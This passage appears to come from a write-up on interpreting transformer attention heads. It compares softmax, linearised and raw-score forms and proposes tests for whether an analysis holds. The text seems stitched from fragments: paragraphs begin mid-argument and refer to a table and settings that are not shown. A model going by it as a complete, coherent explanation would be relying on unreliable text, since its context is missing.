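A conclusion drawn from the softmax-free form fails if restoring one part of softmax changes the behaviour, and the table shows which part is responsible. In this head, strong competition appears only when both parts are present. Anyone making these replacements inside a complete model should first rescale the head's output by a constant to restore its usual size. Otherwise, the later layers may fail only because their input is too large or too small. Conclusions about learning require training each version from scratch.

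If the prompt grows and one token in 101 still matches, both outputs stay the same, so the gap remains 4.29. A gap caused by too few Gaussian tokens would shrink. On real text, one can plot the gap against prompt length. If the gap levels off or grows, an appeal to the long-prompt limit fails.

**Irrelevant tokens.** Now there is still only one match, but the number of other tokens rises from 100 to 1,000, with the same mix of scores. The match's softmax weight falls from 57% to 12%, and its linearised weight falls from 5.9% to 0.6%. To restore the original weight, the match's score must rise from 5 to 7.3 with softmax, but to about 58 with linearised softmax. A softmax-free prediction of how much text a head can search is wrong if the real head keeps finding the match well beyond the predicted length. The real head may also lose the match as the text grows, because the match's softmax weight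 falls too unless its score rises.

Adding a constant to every score tests whether a conclusion depends on a term that softmax cancels. Adding 1 leaves the softmax and linearised softmax outputs unchanged but raises the raw-score output from 0.99 to 2.08. A softmax model always passes, so the test checks only the analysis. For example, an explanation based on raw scores might attribute a larger output to a query that matches every token slightly better, although this has no effect on the real head.

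The analyst's conclusion passes only the last test. The analyst should either limit it to queries about a tenth as strong or repeat the work with the exponential and the row total in place. Any findings about which features give a token a high score still hold, because the head computes those scores whether or not softmax follows.
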